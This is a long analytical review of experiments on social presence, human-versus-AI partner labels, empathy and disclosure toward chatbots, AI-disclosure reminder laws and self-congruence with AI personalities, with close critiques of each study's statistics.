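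The average score for the partner's copresence was 38.8 with the human face, 38.4 with no image and 33.5 with the abstract face. Nowak concluded that the abstract face had made the partner seem less present. However, in a 2003 journal article, apparently about the same experiment, Nowak and Frank Biocca reported that the abstract face produced more copresence than either the human face or no image. They suggested that a human-like image raises expectations, and that presence falls when the partner fails to meet them.

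The two accounts may disagree because the dissertation's scales were read in opposite directions. Nowak wrote the script to make the partner sound highly qualified, and reports that students who saw the human face or no image found her credible. Yet the average score on a ten-item scale of satisfaction with the partner was only about 18, in a range from 10 to 41, so low scores probably meant greater satisfaction. If low scores also meant greater copresence, the abstract face came out best, as the article reports.

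Weng and colleagues cite the 2003 article as evidence that highly human-like characters create more presence, but that conclusion comes from the dissertation, not the article.

Raised expectations are a plausible explanation, since the human face moved haltingly and belonged to a partner who allowed each student only three turns to speak. But Nowak did not measure what students expected, and the dissertation also used expectations to explain the opposite result, arguing that the abstract face was too far from what students imagined a partner would look like. Because expectations can explain both results, separate evidence is needed to show that they matter. After showing people the face and before playing the voice, researchers could ask them what they expect.

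On either reading, Nowak's human face had practically no advantage over a voice in an empty room (a d of 0.05 at most). What partners can exchange may matter more than how they look. *Effect of Social Actors Perceived Agency on Social Presence in Computer-Mediated Communication* describes an experiment in which people played an image-recognition game against a computer that some of them believed was a person. Letting players exchange emoticons with their opponent between rounds raised all three measures of presence, though this was an easy test to pass, since it seems to compare a little communication with almost none.

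### Presence as an explanation

Researchers are interested in presence largely for its possible effects. Presence is central to Weng and colleagues' framework, in which human-like design creates presence, which then affects trust, warmth and willingness to use a machine. Araujo's experiment, a standard citation for the first step, also tested the second.

Araujo asked 175 people to change the delivery address for an imaginary flower order by messaging a chatbot for up to three minutes. Half of them used "Emma", which wrote informally and which they greeted with "hello". The rest used "ChatBotX", which wrote in computer-like language and which they activated with "start". Araujo also varied the introduction, telling some people only that they would interact with a "virtual agent" and others that the agent used artificial intelligence.

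Emma seemed considerably more human-like than ChatBotX, with a d of about 0.7 on the direct scale and 0.6 on Kim and Sundar's adjectives. But Emma did not produce significantly more social presence overall (d ≈ 0.16). It did so only among people whom Araujo had told about artificial intelligence beforehand, partly because ChatBotX seemed less present after that introduction. Weng and colleagues and *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* both cite the experiment as showing that human-like cues increase presence, without mentioning that the effect was limited to this group.

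Araujo suggested that exchanging messages might be enough to create presence, whatever the chatbot's name or manner. That would explain the similar scores, but so would an effect too small to detect. With 175 people, the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in presence to an increase of nearly half a standard deviation.

Emma increased people's emotional connection to the flower company by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale. Araujo measured this connection by asking whether the company "actually cares about me" and "really understands me". Using mediation analysis, Araujo attributed 0.24 points of the increase to social presence and almost none to either kind of anthropomorphism. Emma had no significant effect on satisfaction or general attitudes to the company.

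These figures are inconsistent. An indirect effect cannot be estimated much more precisely than its path *a*, which here is the non-significant effect of Emma on presence. That effect is only about as large as its own *standard error*, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. So the indirect effect of 0.24 should have a standard error of about 0.24 or more, but Araujo reports 0.05.

The standard error for Emma's total effect on emotional connection is also too small. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.63, so comparing two equal groups drawn from 175 people should give a standard error of about

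2 × 1.63 / √175 ≈ 0.25.

Araujo reports a standard error of 0.041 for emotional connection. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, the introduction and whether the address change succeeded. Adjustments can make an estimate more precise, but these four variables would have to explain about 97% of the variation in how connected people felt to reduce the standard error this far. The standard errors for satisfaction and attitudes look normal, so something probably went wrong in analysing or reporting emotional connection. With a standard error of 0.25, Emma's total effect on emotional connection would still be just about significant, but the part attributed to presence would be indistinguishable from zero.

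Even if the numbers were right, path *b* could not establish that presence causes emotional connection, because Araujo did not randomly assign the feeling of presence. A customer might have felt less alone because they felt understood, rather than the reverse. The analysis also has to separate the contribution of presence from those of two measures of human-likeness. Since the scales overlap, a few words in a questionnaire could affect which of them appears to matter.

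### Conversational tone, seven years apart

Two experiments on customer service chatbots provide a better test of whether tone affects presence. They varied *conversational human voice*, a style that makes an organisation's messages sound like a person talking rather than a corporate notice. In *Menselijke chatbots* (Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, 2019), 125 people chatted with a travel company's chatbot. The chatbot either used this style or did not, and the company was either familiar or unfamiliar. The conversational style improved attitudes to the brand and made it seem warmer, and in the researchers' analysis, social presence explained both effects. The style did not affect how competent the brand seemed.

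The near-replication from Tilburg University, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, appeared online in April 2026. The conversational style again increased presence, and presence again went with better attitudes to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant total effect on warmth. It again made no clear difference to competence, and the company's familiarity didn't seem to matter.

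The increase in presence is the more trustworthy part of this result because the researchers assigned the style in both experiments and found an effect in the same direction each time. The link from presence to brand attitude has the same weakness as Araujo's path *b*.

The effects may be smaller because chatbots have improved. If even a plain chatbot now feels like company, a friendly tone adds less. Most people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiments found an ordinary language model human-like, which fits this explanation.

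Another explanation is statistical. With 125 people split between two styles, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.35, so the 2019 study may have overestimated the effect, as the original politeness experiment probably did. A repeat would then find a smaller effect even if neither chatbots nor people had changed.

The plain chatbot's scores could help distinguish these explanations. If the baseline has risen, the plain version should score higher than it did in 2019, while the conversational version scores about the same. If the original study overestimated the effect, there is no reason to expect the plain version's score to have risen.

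People's standards may also have risen, which complicates even this comparison. Someone who talks to a fluent language model every day may find a scripted travel chatbot less lifelike than they would have in 2019. This would fit the argument in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that the threshold for social responses has risen. Rising standards would lower the scores of old-fashioned chatbots, while better technology would raise the scores of new ones, and the two effects could cancel out. A single experiment could separate them by giving the same group of people an old and a new chatbot, each in a plain and a conversational version.

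### When company is unwelcome

Most of this research assumes that more social presence is better. That is reasonable for a flower shop that wants customers to feel cared for, but people do not always want company, especially when they are trying to think.

In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a writing assistant using GPT-4o. All three suggested changes and left comments on the writer's text. The most machine-like version waited until the writer pressed a button. Another made suggestions that appeared instantly while the writer was typing. The most human-like version also made suggestions while the writer typed, but it had its own cursor, which wandered through the text, fidgeted and typed each suggestion letter by letter. The researchers based its movements partly on how eight of their colleagues behaved when editing someone's essay.

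Each of 48 people spent up to about 25 minutes writing an opinion piece about smartphones with one of three versions of a writing assistant, then briefly tried the other two. In interviews, people said the assistants that worked alongside them felt more human, but several disliked this. One said it was "like somebody was watching me". Another felt that something was chasing their cursor and that they needed to type faster, and a third compared their own typing unfavourably with the assistant's. Some also changed how they wrote. One stopped putting down rough ideas because comments arrived before the thought was finished, and another paused mid-sentence to see what the assistant would do.

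Some of this discomfort had little to do with human-likeness, since any pop-up can distract someone who is writing. But the cursor seems to have added to it by making the AI's reading visible. One participant pointed out that the version without a cursor was presumably reading the whole text too. An AI that feels present can apparently also make writers feel watched. When participants compared the experience to working with people, the comparison was not always favorable. One said it was like writing with a stranger, and another preferred that human colleagues not hover over unfinished work either.

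The cursor also helped by showing people which part of the text the assistant was working on, so they could work elsewhere in it. One person was more willing to accept suggestions that seemed to have taken some effort. Others soon stopped noticing the cursor, and one found the assistant easier to ignore than a colleague because there were no feelings to hurt.

Yin and colleagues inferred social presence from these interviews and did not measure it separately. The interviews show that presence can be unpleasant, but not how often. They also suggest that different questionnaires could give the same experience opposite scores. A writer who feels watched would probably say that they did not feel alone, and so score high on Araujo's item about being alone, but might also call the experience cold and impersonal, and so score low on the adjectives that Short and colleagues used. To find out whether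 presence is good for people, researchers need to measure the feeling of company separately from whether people like it.

Other research suggests similar drawbacks. Weng and colleagues describe research in which the presence of human-like service robots made people perceive more psychological risk and expect worse service. They also note that people who worry about privacy may avoid a device regardless of its social presence.

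### The uncanny valley without a face

Some of Yin and colleagues' participants called the assistant "creepy" or "eerie", which the researchers connect to the *uncanny valley*. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like machines more as they become more human-like, until the machines are almost human and suddenly seem eerie. His idea is about bodies and faces, so applying it to chat requires another sense in which a machine can be almost human.

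Yin and colleagues' questionnaires seem at first to show such a valley. People rated the assistant as a communication partner, and their total ratings averaged 76 for the version that waited, 65 for the version that interrupted without a cursor and 77 for the version with a cursor. Because the version in between did worst, the researchers concluded that designers should make an assistant's behaviour either fully human-like or fully machine-like.

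But participants rated the version designed to be in between as the least human-like. It scored 15.5 on the part of the questionnaire about human-like communication, compared with 19.5 for the version that waited and 20.0 for the version with a cursor. Popularity rose in the same order, with no valley. In an uncanny valley, the eerie version would also be the one with low scores. Yet one of the clearest complaints of creepiness was about someone typing at the same time as the participant, which sounds like the version with the cursor, the most popular of the three.

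With 16 people per version, the scores are too uncertain to support much of a theory. Several differences were borderline, and the most human-like and most machine-like versions did not differ significantly on any measure. The study also had no version that waited for a request and then used a cursor, so it cannot show what the cursor does without the interruptions.

Disappointed expectations may explain these results better than an uncanny valley does. An assistant that joins in uninvited behaves like a colleague, so people may expect it to know what they are about to write, as a colleague who had discussed the essay with them might. Several participants complained that it didn't. Yin and colleagues suggest something similar, and Weng and colleagues also use mismatched expectations to explain why some robots seem eerie. Unlike the uncanny valley, this explanation does not require a chatbot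 to be nearly human. A crude chatbot could disappoint people if its introduction led them to expect too much, and a very human-like one could avoid this by doing what they expected.

In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne and colleagues (2020) found limited evidence that speakers with more human-like voices seemed less eerie.

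## Whether it matters that the partner is known to be an AI

People's expectations of a partner depend partly on whether they think it is human. A person and the chatbot Nora would write different messages, and a user would also hold different beliefs about them, so comparing two ordinary conversations cannot show whether the messages or the beliefs affect the user. Researchers therefore keep the messages the same and vary only the *partner label*, what they tell participants about the partner. For example, they might show everyone the same sympathetic reply but tell a randomly chosen half that a student wrote it and the rest that a chatbot did.

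CASA in its strong form predicts little difference between partners believed to be human and those known to be AI, because a sympathetic reply should trigger the same habits in either case. Nass and Moon wrote in 2000 that, with a few exceptions, people had not responded more socially to partners they believed to be human.

The main competing theory in research on virtual characters is the *threshold model of social influence*, which Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed in 2002. In this model, people respond socially to any partner they believe to be human, but to a machine only if it behaves realistically enough. Knowing that the partner is a machine should therefore matter a great deal when its behavior is crude and much less when it behaves like a person.

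### Virtual characters

To test both theories, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, had 83 people from the Los Angeles area talk to an animated woman on a screen. A recorded voice asked about a special experience from the day before, the qualities they were proudest of and the biggest disappointment of their lives. The researchers told half the participants that the character was a computer program and the other half that it copied the movements of another participant in a different room. In fact, the same system ran the character for everyone. For half of each group, the character nodded as they spoke. For the rest, it blinked and shifted its posture but never nodded.

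People said nearly twice as much to the nodding character as to the unresponsive one (226 words against 119, d ≈ 0.6) and felt a stronger mutual awareness with it. They also thought it weaker and more naive, perhaps because it nodded at everything. The only detectable effect of the label was that people who thought they were talking to a program felt more scared or ashamed afterwards (d ≈ 0.5). Contrary to the threshold model, the label mattered no more for the unresponsive character than for the nodding one. The researchers concluded that a character's behaviour matters more than what people believe it to be.

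That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The researchers tested about 20 outcomes, so we would expect chance alone to produce one significant effect of the label and one of the behaviour. They found three effects of behaviour, but if the outcomes were independent, three or more would turn up about 8% of the time even if nodding did nothing. The experiment was also too small to show that labels don't matter, because it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was at least 0.6. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* reports that Appel and colleagues later used the same character and found that people felt more social presence when they believed a real person was behind it.

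A meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues (2015) found that virtual characters generally had more social influence on people who believed a human controlled the characters. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* that this analysis combined opinions, emotions, task performance and bodily reactions into a single measure of influence. The average could therefore hide a large effect on one kind of response and none on another.

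Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss analysed social presence, opinions of the character and behaviour separately in a meta-analysis of 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. Believing that a human controlled the character raised social presence by 0.65 standard deviations and improved opinions of the character by 0.30, but had no detectable effect on behaviour. They concluded that this belief affects deliberate judgements but not automatic behaviour.

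Part of the effect on social presence may come from how the questions are worded. In one item, von der Pütten and colleagues asked respondents whether they felt "in the presence of another person". Someone who has just learned that there is no other person should give a lower score for that reason alone, however much the character felt like company.

The studies in that meta-analysis had about 23 people per group on average. With groups of this size, a true effect of 0.65 would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time. Small samples may therefore explain why *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* found a higher sense of presence when the partner was labeled human in only about half of the studies it covered, even if the effect is real.

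The division between judgements and behaviour is less clear than Felnhofer and colleagues suggest. In Aharoni and Fridlund's experiment, people smiled more at an interviewer they thought was human but did not rate that interviewer differently, which is the opposite pattern. Lim and Reeves found more physiological arousal, a highly automatic response, in people who believed that another player controlled their opponent in a computer game. This result is awkward for CASA because Byron Reeves had helped to found it. Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, in *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*, concluded from three studies that merely believing that an interaction is social improves learning. By contrast, *Asch Experiment Using IVR* found no significant effect of the label on whether people went along with a group of virtual characters.

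People can also behave in ways that look more social when they believe their partner is a machine. *How social opinion influences syntactic processing* describes an experiment by Bergmann and colleagues in which people adopted more of their partner's wording and grammar when they believed the voice they heard was a computer's. The difference disappeared when they could also see a video of the partner. Copying someone's phrasing is often a sign of rapport, but people may copy a computer because they doubt it will understand anything else.

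### Where the human partner has an advantage

Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that compared a machine with a human partner who performed equally well. People were considerably less generous and helpful to the machine (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations). They also found it less competent (0.46) and less likeable (0.35). But they took almost the same risks in trusting it (0.02), and their own work on a task was just as good.

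The gap in generosity is a problem for the strong form of CASA, because people who share out of habit should share with a computer too. The gap is also reasonable, since many of these studies use games in which participants divide money with a partner, and a computer has no use for money.

These figures reflect more than the label, because some studies compared a robot with a human. People liked the machine 0.54 standard deviations less when the two partners looked different, but the gap shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant when they looked alike.

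The results also differed between imagined and real interactions. In studies that asked people to imagine dealing with a partner, they rated the machine much lower than the human on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (0.71 lower). In studies with a real interaction, they rated the machine 0.08 higher, which was not a significant difference. People may expect to miss the human more than they do, although the imagined encounters may also have differed from the real ones in other ways. Surveys that ask whether people would like to confide in an AI could underestimate how much they would like it once they had tried it.

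### Closeness under two labels

The most detailed test of the AI label with a language model is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). It used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. 492 students at German universities each spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner of the same gender.

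The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, and used a virtual waiting room and random delays to make the exchange seem live. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory. The AI answers came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had asked in February 2024 to invent six typical students and answer as them. To keep the partners comparable, the researchers gave the human ones the names, ages, home towns and fields of study that the model had invented.

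Participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pairs of overlapping circles, much like the pictures that He and colleagues use to measure self–AI integration. The same choice could therefore count as closeness in one study and as a change in the self in the other.

In the first study, all participants believed that their partner was human. Some discussed light topics and others discussed personal ones, such as their most treasured memory. On personal topics, participants felt closer to their partner when the answers came from the AI (4.48 against 3.85, d ≈ 0.36). Kleinert and colleagues had expected the human answers to create more closeness, especially on personal topics. On light topics the human answers did create more closeness, but the difference was not significant.

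The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to self-disclosure. A program counted words about the self, emotions and other people, which made up 38% of the AI's answers on personal topics and 32% of the humans'. Participants also felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24). But there were only 12 partners, six humans and six AI characters, and their scores differed mainly between the two groups. Anything else that distinguished the AI's answers, such as more polished writing, would have produced a similar correlation.

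The human writers also had reasons to hold back. They knew someone in the same room would read their answers, and the researchers had asked them to spend no more than 90 seconds on each question. The language model had no personal memories to keep private and no one to be embarrassed in front of. Kleinert and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better if they were trying to make a friend.

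The second study covered only personal topics and added 170 people who believed their partner was an AI. Half of them read the AI's answers and half read the humans'. The AI label reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 on average (d ≈ 0.24). The table shows the average for each combination. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are back-calculated from the published averages.

| | Participants believed the partner was human | Participants believed the partner was an AI |
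|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 3.85 | 3.69 |
| AI-written answers | 4.48 | 3.75 |

The AI's advantage of 0.63 points shrank to about 0.06 under the AI label. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which matches these averages. But the label's effect on the AI's advantage was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155). With about 85 people in each group, the true advantage under the AI label could be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.6 points. The experiment shows that the AI label reduces closeness overall, but not that it cancels the advantage of AI-written answers.

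If the label does reduce closeness more for the AI's answers, the reason may be that those answers were fiction. Participants who know that an AI wrote about a treasured memory know that it never happened, so they don't learn something about a person, as they would if they believed a student had written it. An honest label might reduce closeness less for a chatbot that did not claim to have a past.

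### When the label has its effect

Participants also rated their closeness near the start, after the partner had given only a name, age, home town and field of study. By the end, closeness had risen by about 1.21 points among people who believed their partner was human and 1.03 among those who believed it was an AI. Subtracting these increases from the final averages gives starting averages of roughly 2.96 and 2.69, so about 0.27 of the final gap of 0.45 existed before the personal questions began. The AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it reduced the later increase, and the difference between the two increases is small enough to be due to chance.

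Kleinert and colleagues had planned to compare only the final ratings, because the early ones already reflect people's attitudes to AI. That is the right way to measure the label's total effect, but the increases from the early to the final ratings are more informative about what happens during a conversation. They suggest that people who know they are talking to an AI still warm to it at nearly the usual rate.

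The consent form told people whether their partner would be a human or an AI, so anyone who disliked the idea of chatting with an AI could leave before the experiment began. The label's effect on students in general may therefore be larger than the effect measured here.

Prewritten answers cannot respond to what the participant has said, which removes much of what makes a conversation friendly. *Human or Not?* (Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used live conversation instead. Trained research assistants chatted for 30 minutes with 126 people, who each believed their partner was either a bot or a human. People who believed their partner was human reported a more positive relationship. But the participant's belief can also change what the partner writes. A participant who writes curtly to a supposed bot may get curter answers from the person typing, and rate the relationship lower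 because of them. This also happens in real life, but it means that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the belief itself.

### Empathy from a supposed human

Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, asked people to describe a recent emotional experience and then wait a minute for a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, but half of the people believed that another participant was writing it and half believed that an AI was. In the first experiment with this design, which had 725 participants, people found the reply more empathic if they thought a human had written it (d = 0.34).

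A smaller replication also found the effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project at Stanford, used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed ratings from 272 people. The effect was 0.47, which Zhao notes is larger than the original. With a sample of this size, though, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the two results are consistent.

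The AI label lowered ratings for some kinds of empathy more than others. In the replication, people who thought an AI had replied rated it significantly lower on sharing their feelings and caring about them. Ratings for understanding them fell less, and the difference was not significant. This suggests participants were reasoning about their partner as well as reacting to the words. Many people would accept that a program can understand a complaint about a boss but not that it can feel angry about it.

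Even so, people rated the AI's replies highly when they were correctly labelled as AI. In the statistical output, the replies averaged 8.5 out of 10 with the AI label and 9.2 with the human one. The text of Zhao's report gives slightly lower averages with a similar gap.

These ratings do not measure whether the reply helped. Someone might rate an AI lower for empathy but still feel just as much better afterwards, because the advice was good or because writing about the problem was a relief. An experiment that also measured people's mood an hour later could separate how much the reply helped from what people thought of its author.

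Knowing that an AI wrote a reply can also reverse a comparison between human and AI writing. Kleinert and colleagues cite work by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) in which AI-written replies to people's emotional situations did better than human-written ones until participants realised an AI had written them. A study that hides the source and finds AI more empathic than people is therefore weak evidence of how the same replies would fare in an app that tells users it is an AI.

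### What people disclose, and to whom

Some experiments have found that people disclose more to a chatbot when it is introduced as human, which runs against one common argument for chatbots in mental health care, that people will tell a machine what they would not tell a person. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults each chatted with two identical scripted chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both asked about topics such as health, work and social life.

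People wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Yet most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concludes that the introduction itself caused the effect, whether or not participants believed it. If so, this would be good evidence for mindless responses.

But someone who only suspects that the partner is an AI, and still sees a one-in-five chance that a research assistant is reading, has a good reason to write a proper answer. In a sample of 22, a few people who fully believed Sam was real could also account for much of the difference. And because everyone met both partners, participants could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

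Experiments on labels have measured disclosure in several ways, which partly explains their different results.

| Study | Measure of disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| von der Pütten and colleagues | number of personal qualities mentioned; intimacy of the disappointment described | no detectable effect of the label |
| Kleinert and colleagues | number of words | more to a supposed human (198 against 182) |
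| | share of words about the self, emotions and other people | no difference |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | number of words; participants' own impression | more to a supposed human |
| | strength of the emotions expressed | more to a supposed chatbot |

Labelling the partner as human seems to make people write more, but there is little sign that it makes them reveal more intimate things. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers to a supposed AI as a lack of motivation. People may also feel less need to explain themselves to a machine or to write at length out of politeness.

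Research finding that people disclose more to machines mostly concerns sensitive information. Von der Pütten and colleagues cite reviews showing that people reveal more intimate details when they feel anonymous, such as when alone at a computer, than when another person is present. This is compatible with the results in the table. A user might tell Sam more about a week at work but be more willing to tell D12 how much they drink, because nobody is there to disapprove.

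Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies of self-disclosure and found an average difference of 0.025 standard deviations between human and machine partners, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21. The label may make no difference, or people may talk more to humans but more frankly to machines, so that the two effects cancel out. The results did not vary significantly between studies, but nine studies are too few to rule out such cancelling.

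More disclosure is also not always better. In *Look into my eyes*, an animated character interviewed eyewitnesses, who said afterwards whether they thought a computer or a hidden person had controlled it. Both groups reported about the same amount of correct information, but witnesses who thought it was a computer were more accurate (94%, compared with between 89% and 90%), perhaps because they felt less pressure to fill gaps. That group had only 14 people, and they had formed the belief themselves, so they may just have been more careful observers.

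In a better test, researchers would ask participants about facts that can be checked, some embarrassing and some not, and randomly assign whether the partner is labelled a machine. If anonymity is what matters, the machine label should increase honest answers only to the embarrassing questions. It should also no longer have this effect if participants learn that the company's staff read the conversations.

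### Reminders

Some laws now require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human. California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires this for companion chatbots if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI even if no one would be misled. By default, it must also remind the minor of this at least every three hours of continuing conversation and suggest a break. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, whatever the user's age.

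The label experiments suggest that telling people their partner is an AI weakens their social responses without removing them. People who knew from the start that their partner was an AI still felt closer to it after 15 minutes and rated its replies highly for empathy. Most participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study found the chatbot human-like even though the researchers had told them it was an AI.

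A reminder would probably have even less effect than a label. The experiments compare people who believe their partner is human with people who believe it is an AI, whereas someone who has used Nora for months already knows it is an AI, so a reminder gives them no new information. For such users, the relevant evidence comes from the groups with the AI label, which still responded socially. The label's effect would be a better guide for someone who had mistaken a chatbot for a person, which is the case California's rule for adults covers.

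A reminder could still work by drawing attention to something the user knows but is not thinking about. In Lee's model, people judge a chatbot as a machine only when something makes them consider the source, and a notice in the middle of an absorbing conversation might do that. Timing would then matter a good deal, because a teenager in California who talks to Nora for an hour every evening would never reach the three-hour reminder. It could also be unkind to interrupt someone who is describing a bereavement to remind them that they are talking to a machine.

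The label experiments cannot show whether reminders affect regular users of a companion app, because participants learned the label before the conversation began and were strangers to their partner. Researchers could randomly assign regular users to see a notice that the companion is an AI, a notice that suggests a break, or no notice. California's reminder for minors combines the first two, so researchers could not tell which part caused any change in how teenagers used an app. The study would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the label's effect on closeness.

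## Self-congruence: how alike the AI and the user seem

A user who knows that Nora is software can still feel that they share a sense of humour. This perceived match, or self-congruence, comes between seeing an AI as human-like and making it part of the self in the chain of effects. Experimental support for it is patchy. People tend to prefer an AI that shares their opinions, but results for a shared personality are inconsistent. Users may also come to describe themselves as slightly more like the AI, although the result of the main experiment on this has another plausible explanation.

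### Brands and the self-image

Consumer researchers have long argued that people favour products whose image fits how they see themselves. Joseph Sirgy, who has written about the idea since the 1980s, calls this fit *self-congruity*. Sirgy, Lee and Yu give the example of a consumer who considers both Apple users and themselves creative. The fit leads the consumer to identify with the brand. The fit can also be with the ideal self, as when someone buys an Apple computer because they would like to be more creative.

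Sirgy, Hohenstein and colleagues (2007) summarise earlier research in which self-congruity affected people's attitudes to a brand, their intention to buy and their loyalty to a shop. Some of the effect was direct, and the rest came through *functional congruity*, which is how well the product seems to do what the buyer wants. For example, a runner who likes the image of a brand of shoes may also think the shoes are better made.

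The theory could fit chatbots less well than brands. In the Apple example, consumers compare themselves with the people who use the product, whereas Nora's users can compare themselves with Nora's own character. People also often choose a matching brand to show others who they are, a reason that hardly applies to someone who talks to a companion app alone.

### Asking about a match or calculating it

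Researchers can measure self-congruence by asking people directly whether an AI is like them. Alternatively, they can obtain two sets of trait ratings, one for the user and one for the AI, and calculate the distance between them. The simplest formula adds up the gaps:

D = |u₁ − a₁| + |u₂ − a₂| + … + |uₖ − aₖ|

Here *u* is the user's score on a trait, *a* is the AI's score on the same trait, and *k* is the number of traits. Suppose a user scores 60 out of 100 for cheerfulness, 75 for being organised and 30 for jealousy, while Nora scores 80, 70 and 10. The distance is 20 + 5 + 20 = 45, or 15 points per trait. A smaller distance means a closer match. Some researchers square the gaps, add them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The result here is about 28.7.

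The direct question measures whether the AI seems similar to the user, which is what the theory is about. But people may say that Nora is like them only because they like Nora. Calculating a distance reduces this problem, especially if the AI's ratings don't come from the user, but it can include differences that the user never noticed or doesn't care about. It also ignores direction. A Nora who is 20 points more cheerful than the user is as distant as one who is 20 points less cheerful, though a user who wants to be more cheerful would probably feel closer to the first.

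Another difficulty is that human personality questionnaires may not work on machines. *The Artificial Personality Model* reports three experiments with 395 people in total, in which some human traits, such as agreeableness, partly carried over to conversational agents, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait. In the third experiment, a standard human questionnaire gave unreliable scores that did not group into recognisable traits. The paper also cites work by Zierahn and colleagues (2026) on questionnaires that other researchers had rewritten for language models. The new questions made sense for a model, but the answers still did not group into the five traits that psychologists find in people.

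If extraversion in an AI is not the same trait as extraversion in a person, the difference between their scores is a poor measure of how alike they are. This would be a problem for research on matching AI personalities to users, because extraversion is one of the traits experimenters match most often.

### The 2022 framework

Alabed and colleagues applied the idea of self-congruence to AI in their 2022 framework. It has four steps:

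1. An AI imitates human behaviour, and the user sees it as human-like to some degree.
2. Because the AI seems human-like, the user perceives a match between it and his or her own self.
3. The match leads the user to take the AI into his or her self-concept, which is self–AI integration.
4. Integration has consequences for the person, for groups and for society. Examples are an emotional connection with the AI and "digital dementia", a popular term for the loss of memory and other mental skills that some people blame on relying on devices.

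The framework also includes moderators, factors that could strengthen or weaken these effects. They include the user's traits, the situation, social exclusion and *self-construal*, which is whether people define themselves more by their relationships or as separate individuals. For example, someone whose friends have stopped inviting them out might be more likely to see Nora as similar to themselves. Someone who defines themselves by their relationships might be more likely to see Nora as part of who they are.

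Alabed and colleagues proposed these steps as hypotheses, based on research in psychology, marketing and human–computer interaction. Alabed, Javornik and colleagues later interviewed users and described relationships with conversational AI along two dimensions, one of which was self-congruence.

The second step needs an extra assumption. Seeing Nora as human-like lets users compare Nora's personality with their own, but they may find it tiresome and quite unlike theirs. Anthropomorphism should therefore produce self-congruence only when the AI's apparent personality suits the user, whether by chance or by design.

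Experiments on matched personality do not test this step directly, because they vary the AI's personality and not how human it seems. They do test whether a match matters to people, which the framework depends on. If users don't care whether an AI is like them, it is harder to see why likeness would lead them to make it part of the self.

### Dominant and submissive computers

Psychologists have found that people are generally drawn to others who resemble them, which is called *similarity-attraction*. A rival idea, *complementarity*, is that people prefer partners who supply what they lack. For example, someone who often loses receipts might want a very organised assistant.

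Nass and colleagues tested similarity-attraction with the same kind of plain desktop computer as in their other experiments. They used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then randomly assigned each to work with a dominant or submissive computer on a problem-solving task. The dominant computer gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both gave the same basic information.

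People noticed the difference in dominance but did not rate either computer as warmer or more competent overall. They gave higher ratings to a computer that matched them, with effect sizes (*d*, converted from the published statistics) of about 0.6 for warmth, 0.7 for satisfaction with the interaction and 1.0 for competence. People with a matching computer were also more satisfied with their own performance (*d* ≈ 0.9).

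These are large effects for a change of wording and turn order. With only 24 matched and 24 mismatched people, they are probably overestimates, like the effect in the politeness experiment. For the personality test, the researchers cite Sandra Bem's 1974 test, which she designed to measure how far people have traits considered masculine or feminine. The experiment may therefore have matched people on gendered ways of speaking as much as on dominance.

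Moon and Nass (1996), in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, gave 88 people two rounds with a computer whose personality either stayed the same or changed between rounds. The computer's personality therefore matched the user's in both rounds, only the second, only the first, or neither. The table gives the published average ratings.

| Rating | Became similar | Always similar | Became different |
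|---|---|---|---|
| Social attraction | 6.06 | 5.12 | 5.91 |
| Intellectual attraction | 7.03 | 6.30 | 5.96 |
| Usefulness | 7.20 | 5.98 | 5.88 |
| Emotional satisfaction | 6.92 | 6.07 | 5.81 |

The computer that became similar to the user did best on all four ratings. Moon and Nass had predicted this from research suggesting that, in friendship, winning someone over can be more rewarding than having their approval from the start. They concluded that users prefer computers that share their personality, and that adaptive software should become more like its user.

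The table gives only weak support for the first conclusion. If people like similarity, the computer that matched them in both rounds should have scored clearly higher than the one that matched them only in the first. It scored only slightly higher on three ratings and much lower on social attraction. The most useful comparison would be with the computer that never matched them, but the paper gives no averages for it.

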